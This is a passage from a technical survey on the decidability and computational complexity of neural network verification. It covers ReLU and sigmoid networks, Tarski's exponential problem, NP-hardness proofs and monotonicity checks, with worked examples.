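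A verification query is a sentence whose only quantifiers are "there exist" at the front. A decidable theory is therefore sufficient for verification, but not necessary. A theory may be undecidable only because of its more complicated sentences, in which case an algorithm can still answer the queries.

Each theory in the table extends the one above it.

| Theory | What it adds | What it can describe | Decidable? |
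|---|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | addition, multiplication by fixed rational numbers | ReLU, max pooling, clipping; boxes, polytopes, L1 balls | yes |
| The real field | multiplication of unknowns | polynomial activations, layer normalisation, L2 balls | yes |
| The real exponential field | e^x | sigmoid, tanh, softmax | open |
| The same with sine | sin x for every real x | sine activations | no |

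### Linear arithmetic and ReLU networks

Bollig extends linear real arithmetic with statements of the form N(x) = y, which mean that the network N outputs y on the input x. The resulting specification language is called neural network logic. A formula can contain many such statements about several networks, under any arrangement of quantifiers.

To decide a formula about ReLU networks, an algorithm first replaces every N(x) = y with the constraints of N's layers. For the running example, the replacement is:

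```
there exist z1, z2, h1, h2 such that
  z1 = x1 + x2 − 1   and   z2 = x1 − x2
  and ((z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0) or (z1 > 0 and h1 = z1))
  and ((z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0) or (z2 > 0 and h2 = z2))
  and y = h1 + h2
```

The result is an ordinary formula of linear real arithmetic, which is decidable. So an algorithm can decide every property of ReLU networks that this logic can express, including robustness. Bollig's other examples include whether a network sorts its inputs, whether two networks always choose the same class, and whether a loan decision ignores a sensitive feature such as gender. The logic can also express whether every possible output value occurs, which requires a "for all" followed by a "there exists".

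One way to decide linear real arithmetic is to eliminate the variables one at a time. Take the statement

there exists an x such that x ≥ y/2 and x ≤ 3 − y

Such an x exists exactly when the lower bound is no greater than the upper bound:

y/2 ≤ 3 − y, or y ≤ 2

When a variable has several bounds, every lower bound must be less than or equal to every upper bound, or strictly less if either bound is strict. If the formula contains "or", the algorithm treats each alternative separately. It rewrites "for all x, F" as "there is no x for which F is false". It works outwards from the innermost quantifier until only comparisons between plain numbers remain, such as 1.2 < 1, which it can check directly.

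In the running example, this method computes the exact set of outputs. Take the pattern with h1 inactive and h2 active, where y = x1 − x2. Substituting x1 = y + x2 into the pattern's inequalities and the limits of the unit square gives y ≥ 0, together with these bounds on x2:

- x2 is at least 0 and at least −y
- x2 is at most 1, at most 1 − y and at most (1 − y)/2

Eliminating x2 leaves 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. Two of the other patterns give the same range, and the last gives y = 0. The statement "some input in the square gives the output y" is therefore equivalent to 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. It follows that the query y > 1.2 is UNSAT, and also that every value between 0 and 1 is an output.

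The method can be slow because ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds turn into a hundred comparisons, and the next elimination starts from those.

Bollig proves decidability differently, using automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits. To handle several variables, an automaton reads their strings in parallel, with the binary points aligned. A small automaton can check an addition digit by digit, tracking the carry, and others can check comparisons and multiplication by a constant. The logical operations then become operations on automata. For "or", the algorithm combines two automata into one that accepts whatever either accepts. For "not", it builds an automaton for the opposite set of strings, and for "there exists an x", it deletes the row of digits for x. The sentence is true if the final automaton accepts anything, which the algorithm can check in time proportional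 to the automaton's size. Some numbers have two binary forms, such as 6.5, which is both 110.1000… and 110.0111…, so the automata have to treat these as equal.

The automata can also recognise whole numbers, so linear real arithmetic stays decidable when we add the statement "x is a whole number". The extended theory covers networks that round values over an unbounded range, even though rounding then has infinitely many pieces. A finite list of cases is therefore sufficient for decidability but not necessary.

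### Multiplying unknowns

The real field allows unknowns to be multiplied by each other. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that its theory is decidable, in work that Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, take as their starting point. Tarski's method also eliminates quantifiers. A familiar example from school algebra is that

there exists an x such that x² + bx + c = 0

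is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c.

This language can express an L2 ball directly, along with any activation that is a polynomial, such as z². It can also express square roots and division. For the two-value layer normalisation discussed earlier, which outputs y = d/√(d² + ε), the constraints are:

there exists an s > 0 such that s² = d² + ε and y·s = d

The same technique removes the rounding problem with batch normalisation, because "s > 0 and s² = 2" describes √2 exactly.

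Transformers with hard attention also fit if the number of words is fixed. Hard attention, which often replaces softmax in theoretical work, puts all the weight on the highest-scoring word or shares it equally among tied words. This gives finitely many cases, and the scores are products of unknowns, so an algorithm can decide every query about such a transformer, even with layer normalisation.

Nonlinear real arithmetic takes much more computation to decide than linear arithmetic. According to Bollig, the running time of Tarski's original algorithm was not bounded by any fixed tower of exponentials, and a method that Collins published in the 1970s reduced it to doubly exponential. For example, 2^(2^n) has 309 digits at n = 10, and each neuron in a network adds unknowns. For a ReLU network with an L2 region, a solver can avoid this general method by solving the nearest-point problem for each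 activation pattern.

The theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, even though Gödel's work implies that no algorithm can decide every sentence about whole numbers with the same operations. This is possible because the language of the real field cannot define the whole numbers. Adding sine lets the language define them. The number π is the only p between 3 and 4 with sin p = 0, and for this p, a real number n is whole exactly when sin(p·n) = 0. The language can then state every sentence about whole-number arithmetic, so its theory is undecidable. This argument needs sine on the whole real line, but a network with a bounded input region uses it only on a bounded interval, where it has finitely many zeros.

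### Exponentials and Tarski's open problem

Tarski also asked whether the theory of the real field remains decidable when the language includes e^x. This is Tarski's exponential function problem. Isac and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a problem about neural networks: an algorithm can decide every verification query for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations if and only if the theory of the real exponential field is decidable. NLReLU is a less common activation that takes the logarithm of a ReLU:

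NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1)

**From networks to exponentials.** Suppose an algorithm decides the exponential field. A verifier can then replace each activation with an equation that the algorithm accepts:

- y = sigmoid(x) becomes y·(e^x + 1) = e^x
- y = tanh(x) becomes y·(e^x + e^(−x)) = e^x − e^(−x)
- y = NLReLU(x) becomes e^y = ReLU(x) + 1

The new query has a solution exactly when the original does. Softmax can also be expressed this way, since p1·(e^y1 + … + e^yn) = e^y1 defines its first output. The same algorithm would therefore decide queries about softmax transformers that take a fixed number of words as input.

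**From exponentials to networks.** For the converse, suppose a complete verifier exists for these networks. It answers only queries that begin with "there exist", while a sentence about exponentials can also contain "for all". Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula about the real exponential field is equivalent to one that uses only "there exist", but Isac and colleagues knew of no general method for finding it. They therefore work with a tamer function,

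e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²))

whose values always lie between 1 and the number e. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to find the equivalent "there exist" formula when this function replaces e^x. They had also shown that an algorithm for this restricted theory would give one for the full exponential field.

The remaining task is to express multiplication and e(x) with linear constraints and the network's activations. Both follow from the natural logarithm. For x ≥ 1,

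ln x = NLReLU(x − 1)

For x between 0 and 1, the construction uses two activations backwards. The constraint x = sigmoid(a) forces a to equal ln x − ln(1 − x), and x = tanh(b) forces 2b to equal ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). Then

a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x) − ln(1 + x) + ln(1 − x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x

At x = 0.5, for example, a = 0, 2b ≈ 1.0986 and NLReLU(0.5) ≈ 0.4055, which gives −0.6931, the logarithm of 0.5.

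For positive p and q, the constraint ln r = ln p + ln q makes r equal to p·q, and a few extra cases handle zero and negative numbers. The constraints b = x·x, a·(b + 1) = 1 and ln y = a express y = e(x) with two multiplications and a logarithm. After these replacements, the formula contains only linear constraints and activations, so the verifier can decide it.

Bollig proves a version of the theorem for neural network logic. Because that logic has both quantifiers, the proof can translate e^x = y directly as ln y = x, without the restricted function. The version by Isac and colleagues is more informative about verifiers because it shows that ordinary queries are already as hard to decide as the whole exponential field.

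The second half of the theorem uses NLReLU, which few networks contain. Verification of networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations is decidable if the theory of the real exponential field is, but the converse is unproved. Verification could therefore be decidable for these networks even if the answer to Tarski's problem is no. Isac and colleagues hoped to remove the need for NLReLU in later work.

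### Schanuel's conjecture

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the exponential field is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The form of the conjecture they need concerns any n real numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others. If it holds, these numbers and their exponentials, 2n numbers in all, include at least n that are not related by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. For 1 and e, the four numbers are 1, e, e and e^e, so the conjecture implies that no such equation relates e and e^e.

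The conjecture matters because an algorithm has to determine whether an expression built from exponentials is exactly zero, and computing its digits can never prove that it is. Schanuel's conjecture limits the ways such an expression can be zero. Macintyre and Wilkie use it to build an algorithm that tests whether a polynomial in x1, …, xn and e^x1, …, e^xn has a real zero, and they show that such a test is enough to decide the whole theory.

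Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof that leads to a simple procedure. Their axioms include the usual rules for an ordered field, e^0 = 1, and the fact that the exponential function is its own derivative. They also require that every nonempty set definable in the language have a least upper bound if it is bounded above. If Schanuel's conjecture holds for the real numbers, these axioms prove or refute every sentence about the exponential field. A program could therefore list all proofs from the axioms until it finds one for the sentence or its negation, though this would be far too slow to use. The axioms are true of the real numbers whether or not the conjecture holds, so the program never gives a wrong answer. In verification terms, it is sound, and it is complete if the conjecture holds.

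Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the exponential field is decidable if and only if a weaker form of Schanuel's conjecture is true. Together with the theorem of Isac and colleagues, this means that anyone who proved a verifier complete for networks with all four activations would also prove this weaker conjecture in number theory.

Both problems were still open in late 2026. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) listed the decidability of the exponential field as a conjecture. In November, D'Aquino and Eterović still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture to prove the main result of *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026).

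### Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer

For some sigmoid networks, decidability doesn't depend on any conjecture. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer, an interval of allowed values for each input, and a property that concerns only the outputs. Their proof replaces each input with its exponential. Suppose a hidden neuron computes

h = sigmoid(2x1 − x2)

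with both inputs between 0 and 1. Let u1 = e^(−x1) and u2 = e^(−x2). Then h = 1/(1 + u1²/u2), which gives

h·(u2 + u1²) = u2

The exponentials are gone, leaving a polynomial equation over the real field. Because e^(−x) decreases as x increases, the input region becomes another box, with u1 and u2 between 1/e and 1.

The theorem applies only if e^b is rational for every hidden-layer bias b and e^(l/d) is rational for every input limit l, where d is a common denominator of the weights. The exponential of a nonzero rational number is always irrational, so this condition excludes almost every network stored on a computer. It even excludes the example above, because 1/e is irrational. Ivanov and colleagues call the condition mild because a tiny change to the parameters is enough to satisfy it, but the proof then applies to a slightly different network.

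A further argument covers rational biases and limits without changing the network. All the exponentials in the formula are then whole-number powers of t = e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator. Tarski's method can eliminate the variables, leaving polynomial inequalities in t with integer coefficients. Since t is transcendental, it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, so computing enough digits of t always shows whether such a polynomial is positive or negative at t.

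The substitution fails for a second hidden layer, which needs both h and its exponential. It also fails if the property compares outputs with inputs, because the formula then contains both x1 and e^(−x1). The second case explains why the result does not conflict with the theorem of Isac and colleagues, whose construction also needs only one hidden layer. In their queries, every variable can be an input, the hidden layer applies one activation to each, and the property links inputs and outputs with linear constraints.

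Ivanov and colleagues showed that verification of sigmoid networks with any number of layers is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Isac and colleagues use a similar translation in the first half of their proof.

### Answers for a slightly relaxed query

A verifier can also avoid testing for exact equality by allowing a small error. The relaxed query loosens every constraint by a rational number δ > 0, so that f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −δ. The verifier may return "UNSAT" only if the original query has no solution, and "δ-SAT" only if the relaxed query has one. If the original query has no solution but the relaxed query does, either answer is acceptable. A problem is δ-decidable if some algorithm always returns an acceptable answer.

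On a bounded region with a single constraint f ≥ 0, such an algorithm can divide the region into boxes so small that f changes by less than δ/3 within each. It then computes f at the centre of each box with an error below δ/3. If any computed value is at least −2δ/3, the true value at that centre is at least −δ, so the algorithm returns δ-SAT. Otherwise, f is below −δ/3 at every centre and therefore negative throughout the region, so the algorithm returns UNSAT.

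The algorithm never has to decide whether a number is exactly zero. It only needs functions that a program can compute to any requested precision, which include the sigmoid and the exponential. Ivanov and colleagues used this approach to show that reachability for sigmoid networks of any depth is δ-decidable.

With δ-decidability, an UNSAT answer still proves the property, but δ-SAT, like a SAT answer found with a tolerance, may mean only that some input nearly violates it. The user can then try a smaller δ, which works when the property holds with some margin. When the margin is zero, no δ may be small enough. For example, sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) equals 1 for every x, so the property that this sum never exceeds 1 is true. Yet every input satisfies the relaxed violation, so the algorithm above returns δ-SAT however small δ is.

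The guarantee is also a poor guide to speed. In the examples Ivanov and colleagues tried, dReach, a tool with a δ-decidability guarantee, could not handle more than a few dozen variables. They instead used Flow\*, which encloses all possible values in a larger set and has no decidability guarantee, but can handle a few hundred neurons per layer. In one test, a network with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output steered an underpowered car up a hill. They divided the starting positions from −0.6 to −0.4 into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90. Each proof took 8 to 24 minutes. The proof failed for the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, where they then found a real counterexample in which the car started at −0.6 and scored 88.

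### Inputs of unlimited length

All the networks so far take a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network reads a sequence instead. At each step, it computes a new list of numbers, its hidden state, from the previous state and the next item in the sequence. Bollig proves that no algorithm can answer the following question for every such network:

Is there a nonempty string of letters for which the network's final output is at least 1/2?

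The theorem assumes a finite alphabet, rational weights, a ReLU layer that updates the state, and a single sigmoid output. The string may have any finite length, and the network computes with exact real numbers. The result also holds if the output must be above 1/2 or exactly 1/2.

The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Each letter has two binary code words, and the problem is to decide whether some string of letters gives the same binary sequence under both codes. The network can store a binary sequence in one number p between 0 and 1. When it reads a bit u, it replaces p with (p + u)/2. Starting from 0, the bits 1, 1, 0 give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, which has the same bits in reverse order. If every code word begins with 1, different sequences give different numbers.

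Let p and q be the numbers for the two codes, and let

r = (p + 1 − q)/2

Then r is exactly 1/2 when the two sequences match. For the "at least" version, the proof uses r(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at r = 1/2. A ReLU layer cannot multiply directly, so Bollig first builds a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states at random, whose probability of accepting a string is r. One can combine two such automata into one whose acceptance probability is the product of theirs. A recurrent ReLU network then tracks the probability of each state, and its output bias shifts the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2.

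The proof needs both unlimited length and unlimited precision. If the sequence can have at most T items, copying the network's layers T times gives an ordinary feed-forward network. The sigmoid outputs at least 1/2 exactly when its input is at least 0, so the question is decidable in linear real arithmetic, even for real-valued inputs. If the hidden layer uses a step function that outputs only 0 or 1, a state with n entries has at most 2^n possible values after the first step. An algorithm can then search all the reachable states, however long the sequence is. Finite-precision arithmetic also leaves only finitely many states.

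Bollig notes that the general transformer architecture, which has an encoder and a decoder and produces symbols until it produces an end marker, is Turing-complete. This means that it can simulate any computer program, assuming exact arithmetic and no limit on the number of symbols. Under those assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every such transformer and input whether the end marker will ever appear, because that algorithm could also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. The result does not apply to a transformer that reads a fixed number of words and produces a single output. If that transformer uses softmax attention, the decidability of queries about it again depends on the exponential field.

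## How hard the decision problem is

Queries about ReLU networks are decidable, but checking every activation pattern takes time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Complexity theory can show whether there is likely to be a method that runs in time polynomial in the size of the query.

The size of a query is the number of bits needed to write down the network, the input region and the forbidden outputs. Bollig writes every weight as a binary numerator and denominator, so a weight of 1/1,000 takes about 11 bits.

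### Certificates for SAT and UNSAT

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is extra information of polynomial length that a program can use to confirm the answer in polynomial time. For a verification query, "yes" means SAT, and the natural certificate is a counterexample.

coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. "Does the property hold?" is the query with its answers swapped, so if the query is in NP, this question is in coNP. A counterexample certifies that the property fails, but a property that holds has no obvious short certificate, since a list of all the activation patterns with a proof for each would be far too long.

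The query is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. So if every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. When verifiers output proofs of their UNSAT answers, some of those proofs are therefore likely to be extremely long.

### Why the query is in NP

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the query is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. It set no limit on the number of digits in the input, and running the network is fast only if that number is small.

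The gap matters because some kinds of constraint force numbers to be enormous. If 50 constraints start from 2 and each squares the previous value, the last value is 2^(2^50), which has more than 10^15 binary digits. Linear constraints can double a value at each step but cannot square it, and 50 doublings of 1 give a number with only 51 binary digits.

Sälzer and Lange avoid the gap by using an activation pattern, with one bit per ReLU, as the certificate. Checking it means building and solving the linear program for that pattern, which takes polynomial time. If the violation contains "or", the certificate also records which alternatives to satisfy. The same argument covers any piecewise-linear activation function.

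Their proof also repairs the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so every satisfiable query has a counterexample short enough to guess. Wurm notes that membership in NP is also a special case of Sontag's 1985 theorem about linear real arithmetic.

### From a logic formula to a network

To show that the query is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true, and every problem in NP can be translated into this one. A small example is

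(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

The translation has four steps:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. The literal "not a" becomes 1 − a.
3. Each clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three literals. This is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 when two or three literals are true.
4. The last layer adds up the clauses, and the query requires the total to equal the number of clauses.

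In the example, the literals of the second clause add up to 2 − a − b + c, so the network computes

y = [1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)] + [1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)]

and the query is whether y can equal 2.

| a | b | c | First clause | Second clause | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third row is a valid solution. The last row also gives y = 2, but 0.5 is neither true nor false. The precondition cannot exclude 0.5, because linear constraints joined by "and" describe a convex region, and a convex region that contains 0 and 1 also contains every point between them.

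The network therefore needs an extra part, or gadget, that pushes each input towards 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues chose a small number ε and computed

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for each input x. They required the result to be between 0 and ε, intending this to leave only inputs within ε of 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the gadget does not do this. When ε is at most 1/2, its output is between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, so it excludes no value in that range. If every input is 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, so the literals of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause outputs 1. The query is therefore SAT for every formula, including the unsatisfiable one made of all eight clauses that combine a, b and c with different negations.

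Their replacement is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which equals the distance from x to 1/2, minus 1/2. It is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the query requires it to be zero for every input. At 0.5 it gives −0.5, which rules out the last row of the table. The query is now SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The finished network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so a program can build it quickly. A verifier that answered every query in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which would prove P = NP. According to Sälzer and Lange, a 2021 version of the Reluplex paper corrected the gadget but not the argument for membership in NP.

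### Hardness in very simple networks

One hidden layer is enough. Sälzer and Lange merge the gadgets and the clauses into a single output. For the example it is

y = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| + |c − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs, for eight in total. With inputs between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to at most 1.5, and they reach 1.5 only when every input is 0 or 1. A false clause then subtracts 1, while a true one subtracts nothing. So y reaches 1.5 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula, as at (1, 0, 0). The input region is a box, and the output constraint is a single equation.

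Sälzer and Lange state that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d. The clause gadget in their proof has a sign error. With c = d = 1, it outputs −1 instead of 1 for a clause with one true literal. Multiplying each literal by −c before it enters the gadget corrects this, and the theorem holds.

In another of their constructions, every ReLU receives only one input. The ReLUs force the inputs to be 0 or 1, and linear constraints on the outputs express the clauses. The problem is hard because linear constraints tie together many either-or choices, even if each choice is simple.

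### Restrictions that make it easier

A network with no nonlinear activations computes a single affine function, so one linear program answers the query, and the problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. This holds only if the specification is also simple. If the precondition could contain "x = 0 or x = 1" for every input, a query could express 3-SAT without any ReLUs.

Sälzer and Lange also point out that the problem is in P when the number of ReLUs is at most some fixed k, since there are at most 2^k linear programs to solve. ReLUs whose phase a solver can quickly determine from the input region do not count towards k. The running time remains polynomial even if k grows logarithmically with the size of the query.

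Convexity helps with only one direction of inequality. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network with one input for each node of a graph and the output

y = the sum of |xi − xj| over all linked pairs of nodes

This function is convex, like the one in the running example, so its maximum on a box occurs at a corner. At a corner, every input is 0 or 1, and y counts the links between the nodes at 0 and the nodes at 1. Finding the largest possible count is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. A box with n inputs has 2^n corners to check, compared with only four in the running example.

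The opposite query, whether y can be at most some number t, is easy for the same network. A solver can replace each h = ReLU(z) with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, which leaves one linear program. If the solution sets some h above ReLU(z), the network's real output at that input is lower, so it also satisfies y ≤ t.

### A fixed number of inputs

A shallow network with few inputs has relatively few linear regions, so a verifier can enumerate them. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that works one layer at a time. It keeps a list of regions with the affine function that the network computes on each. For the next layer, it cuts every region along the boundaries where ReLUs change phase and discards pieces with no volume. At the end, it solves linear programs on the remaining regions. With d inputs, L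 hidden layers and at most n ReLUs per layer, the running time is

n^(L·d) × a polynomial in the size of the query

If d and L are fixed, this is polynomial, but the exponent can be large. With one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies the first factor by 2^5 = 32 for 5 inputs and by 2^784 for 784 inputs.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of the query's size N, with a running time such as 2^d × N². Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that verification almost certainly has no such algorithm, even in the special case of asking whether any input gives a positive output. For networks with L hidden layers, this special case is W[L]-hard in the number of inputs. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems that researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable, and higher classes are probably harder.

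Stronger bounds follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) is a quantity that grows more slowly than n. In the table, ρ is any computable function, however fast it grows, and ℓ is the number of layers including the output layer.

| Networks | Running time that the hypothesis rules out |
|---|---|
| d inputs, any fixed number of hidden layers | ρ(d) × N^o(d) |
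| one input, ℓ layers | ρ(ℓ) × N^o(ℓ) |
| d inputs, ℓ layers | ρ(ℓ, d) × N^o((ℓ + d)²) |

The first row rules out a running time such as N^√d, so enumerating the regions is close to optimal in the worst case.

The proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph in which each node has one of k colours. The problem is to choose one node of each colour so that all the chosen nodes are linked to each other, and the hypothesis implies that solving it takes time with an exponent proportional to k. The network has one input per colour, and each graph node gets a whole number such that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum.

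Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue nodes have 4 and 8, and the only link joins 2 and 4. The network adds three functions, each zero except for narrow spikes of height 1:

- one of the red input, with spikes at 1 and 2
- one of the blue input, with spikes at 4 and 8
- one of the sum of the two inputs, with a spike at 2 + 4 = 6

The inputs (2, 4) give an output of 3, while (1, 4) give only 2 because no link has the sum 5. Each spike takes three ReLUs and is so narrow that the output can exceed 2 only near a linked pair. For k colours, the network needs only k inputs, so a verifier whose running-time exponent grew more slowly than the number of inputs would solve the graph problem too quickly. Each ReLU in the basic construction has only a few nonzero weights, none of them very large, so the problem remains hard even with sparse, moderate weights.

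With unlimited depth, the problem is NP-hard even when the network's input is a single number. That number can store many choices as digits, as 374 stores 3, 7 and 4. The first layers extract the digits one by one, and the later layers check them against a logic formula.

### Random noise in the weights

All these hard networks have carefully chosen weights, so perhaps a small random change would make them easy. Something similar happens with the simplex method for linear programs. Common versions take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but Spielman and Teng proved that a version runs in polynomial time on average after random noise disturbs the problem's numbers.

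Soltanalian shows that noise in the weights does not have this effect on exact verification. An adversary chooses any network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The results are rounded and limited to the range from −2 to 2, while the input region and output threshold stay the same. Suppose a sound and complete verifier's running time, averaged over the noise, were polynomial in the network's size, the length of its numbers and 1/σ for every network the adversary could choose. Then every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists believe this statement, NP ⊆ BPP, is false.

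The result holds even for σ = 2^−11 (about 0.0005) and networks with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and at most three inputs per ReLU.

The proof needs a network whose answer doesn't change when noise is added to the weights. An ordinary translation of 3-SAT is too fragile, because an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that violates only one clause, and noise in thousands of weights could hide that small difference. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which at most 90% of the clauses can be satisfied at once.

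In the new network, each true clause adds 1/3 to the output and each false clause adds nothing. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the network needs no separate gadget. With 960 clauses, the largest output is 320 for a satisfiable formula and at most 288 for any of the other formulas. A threshold of 304 leaves a margin of 16 on each side. By Soltanalian's bound, the noise shifts the output by less than 9 on average, whatever the input. The margin and this bound grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, and the chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

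A randomised algorithm for the formula problem could therefore build the network, add the noise itself and run the verifier with a time limit. The noise level in the theorem is probably lower than necessary. In simulations that combined 128 small networks, noise of 0.042 left the answer unchanged in 99.1% of cases, but at 0.063 adding more networks no longer moved the rate towards 100%.

### What worst-case results imply for trained networks

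Unless P = NP, no sound verifier can answer every ReLU query in polynomial time, so a tool will sometimes take very long or return "unknown". Better engineering can change which queries cause these outcomes and how often, but it cannot prevent them entirely.

The theorems concern families of networks that grow without limit, and each proof builds networks that encode a formula or a graph. There is no evident reason for training to produce such networks, so the theorems do not identify which trained networks are hard to verify. For one fixed network, the number of activation patterns is a constant, so queries about it can be answered in time polynomial in the size of the specification. That constant can be impractically large (2^300 for an ACAS Xu network), but NP-hardness alone gives no lower bound on the time for any particular network.

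Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case but reasonable performance in practice, and the experiments described earlier support this. On the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, for example, the undetermined phases still allowed roughly 10^36 patterns on a typical image, but the verifier took only seconds.

Sälzer and Lange are more pessimistic. They think it unlikely that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks with polynomial-time verification, because practical networks easily meet the conditions in their theorems. Their evidence is strong against classes defined only by depth or weight values, since those classes contain the hard networks, but weaker against classes defined by what training produces. Soltanalian explicitly leaves open the possibility of polynomial-time algorithms for monotone networks, special architectures and networks that training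 has given large margins.

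## Properties that compare runs or alternate quantifiers

Every query so far concerns a single run of a network, but some requirements compare two runs. According to Wurm, regulators in credit scoring and insurance pricing require that a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. No single run can violate this rule, so a counterexample has to be a pair of inputs. Requirements that relate several runs are called hyperproperties.

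### Two copies in one query

To check such a requirement, a user can take two copies of the network, relate their inputs with linear constraints, and run one ordinary query about both outputs. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, call this self-composition, a term from program verification.

In the running example, the question "can y fall as x1 rises?" becomes the following query, with primes marking the second copy:

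```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ x1' ≤ 1
0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
x2' = x2
y  = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2)
y' = ReLU(x1' + x2' − 1) + ReLU(x1' − x2')
y' < y
```

The answer is UNSAT because raising x1 raises the input to each ReLU, a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, and y is the sum of the two outputs. If x2 rises instead while x1 stays fixed, the answer is SAT because y falls from 0.5 at (0.5, 0) to 0 at (0.5, 0.5).

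Without the line x2' = x2, which is easy to forget, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) would count as a violation because x1 rises while y falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the change in x2 causes the fall. The monotonicity formula in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) does not fix the inputs other than the one that rises, so a network can satisfy it only if its output does not depend on them.

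Boetius and Leue also show how to pose such queries to verifiers that accept only boxes as input regions. Here the inputs would be a, b and x2, each ranging freely from 0 to 1. A small network in front passes the smaller of a and b to the first copy as x1 and the larger to the second. This takes one extra ReLU, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) uses the same ReLU as the earlier formula for max(a, b).

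The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of activation patterns. The running example goes from 4 patterns to 16, and an ACAS Xu network goes from about 2 × 10^90 to 4 × 10^180. The constraints relating the two inputs rule out some combinations. In the example, raising x1 cannot switch either ReLU from active to inactive, so each ReLU has three possible phase pairs and 9 combinations remain.

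Approximate methods can lose these ties between the copies. If a solver applies the triangle relaxation to each copy separately, y and y' can each take any value from 0 to 1 at the input (0.5, 0.5). The relaxation therefore allows y = 1 and y' = 0 even when both copies receive this input.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tracks the difference between the two runs at every neuron. If a ReLU's input is larger by d ≥ 0 in the second run, its output is larger by between 0 and d. In the running example, both ReLUs' inputs increase by x1' − x1, so neither output can fall, and the proof needs no splitting. When the bounds are too loose, the paper's tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of a difference instead of on a ReLU's phase. On 817 problems, it solved more instances than methods that split on individual phases.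 SABRE is incomplete because the sign of d does not determine where between 0 and d the change in output lies.

### Monotonicity from the slope

*Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) checks monotonicity with a single copy of the network, by testing whether its slope is ever negative. In the running example, let a1 and a2 be 1 if the corresponding ReLU is active and 0 otherwise. The slope of y is a1 + a2 along x1 and a1 − a2 along x2. The first is never negative, but the second is −1 wherever only h2 is active.

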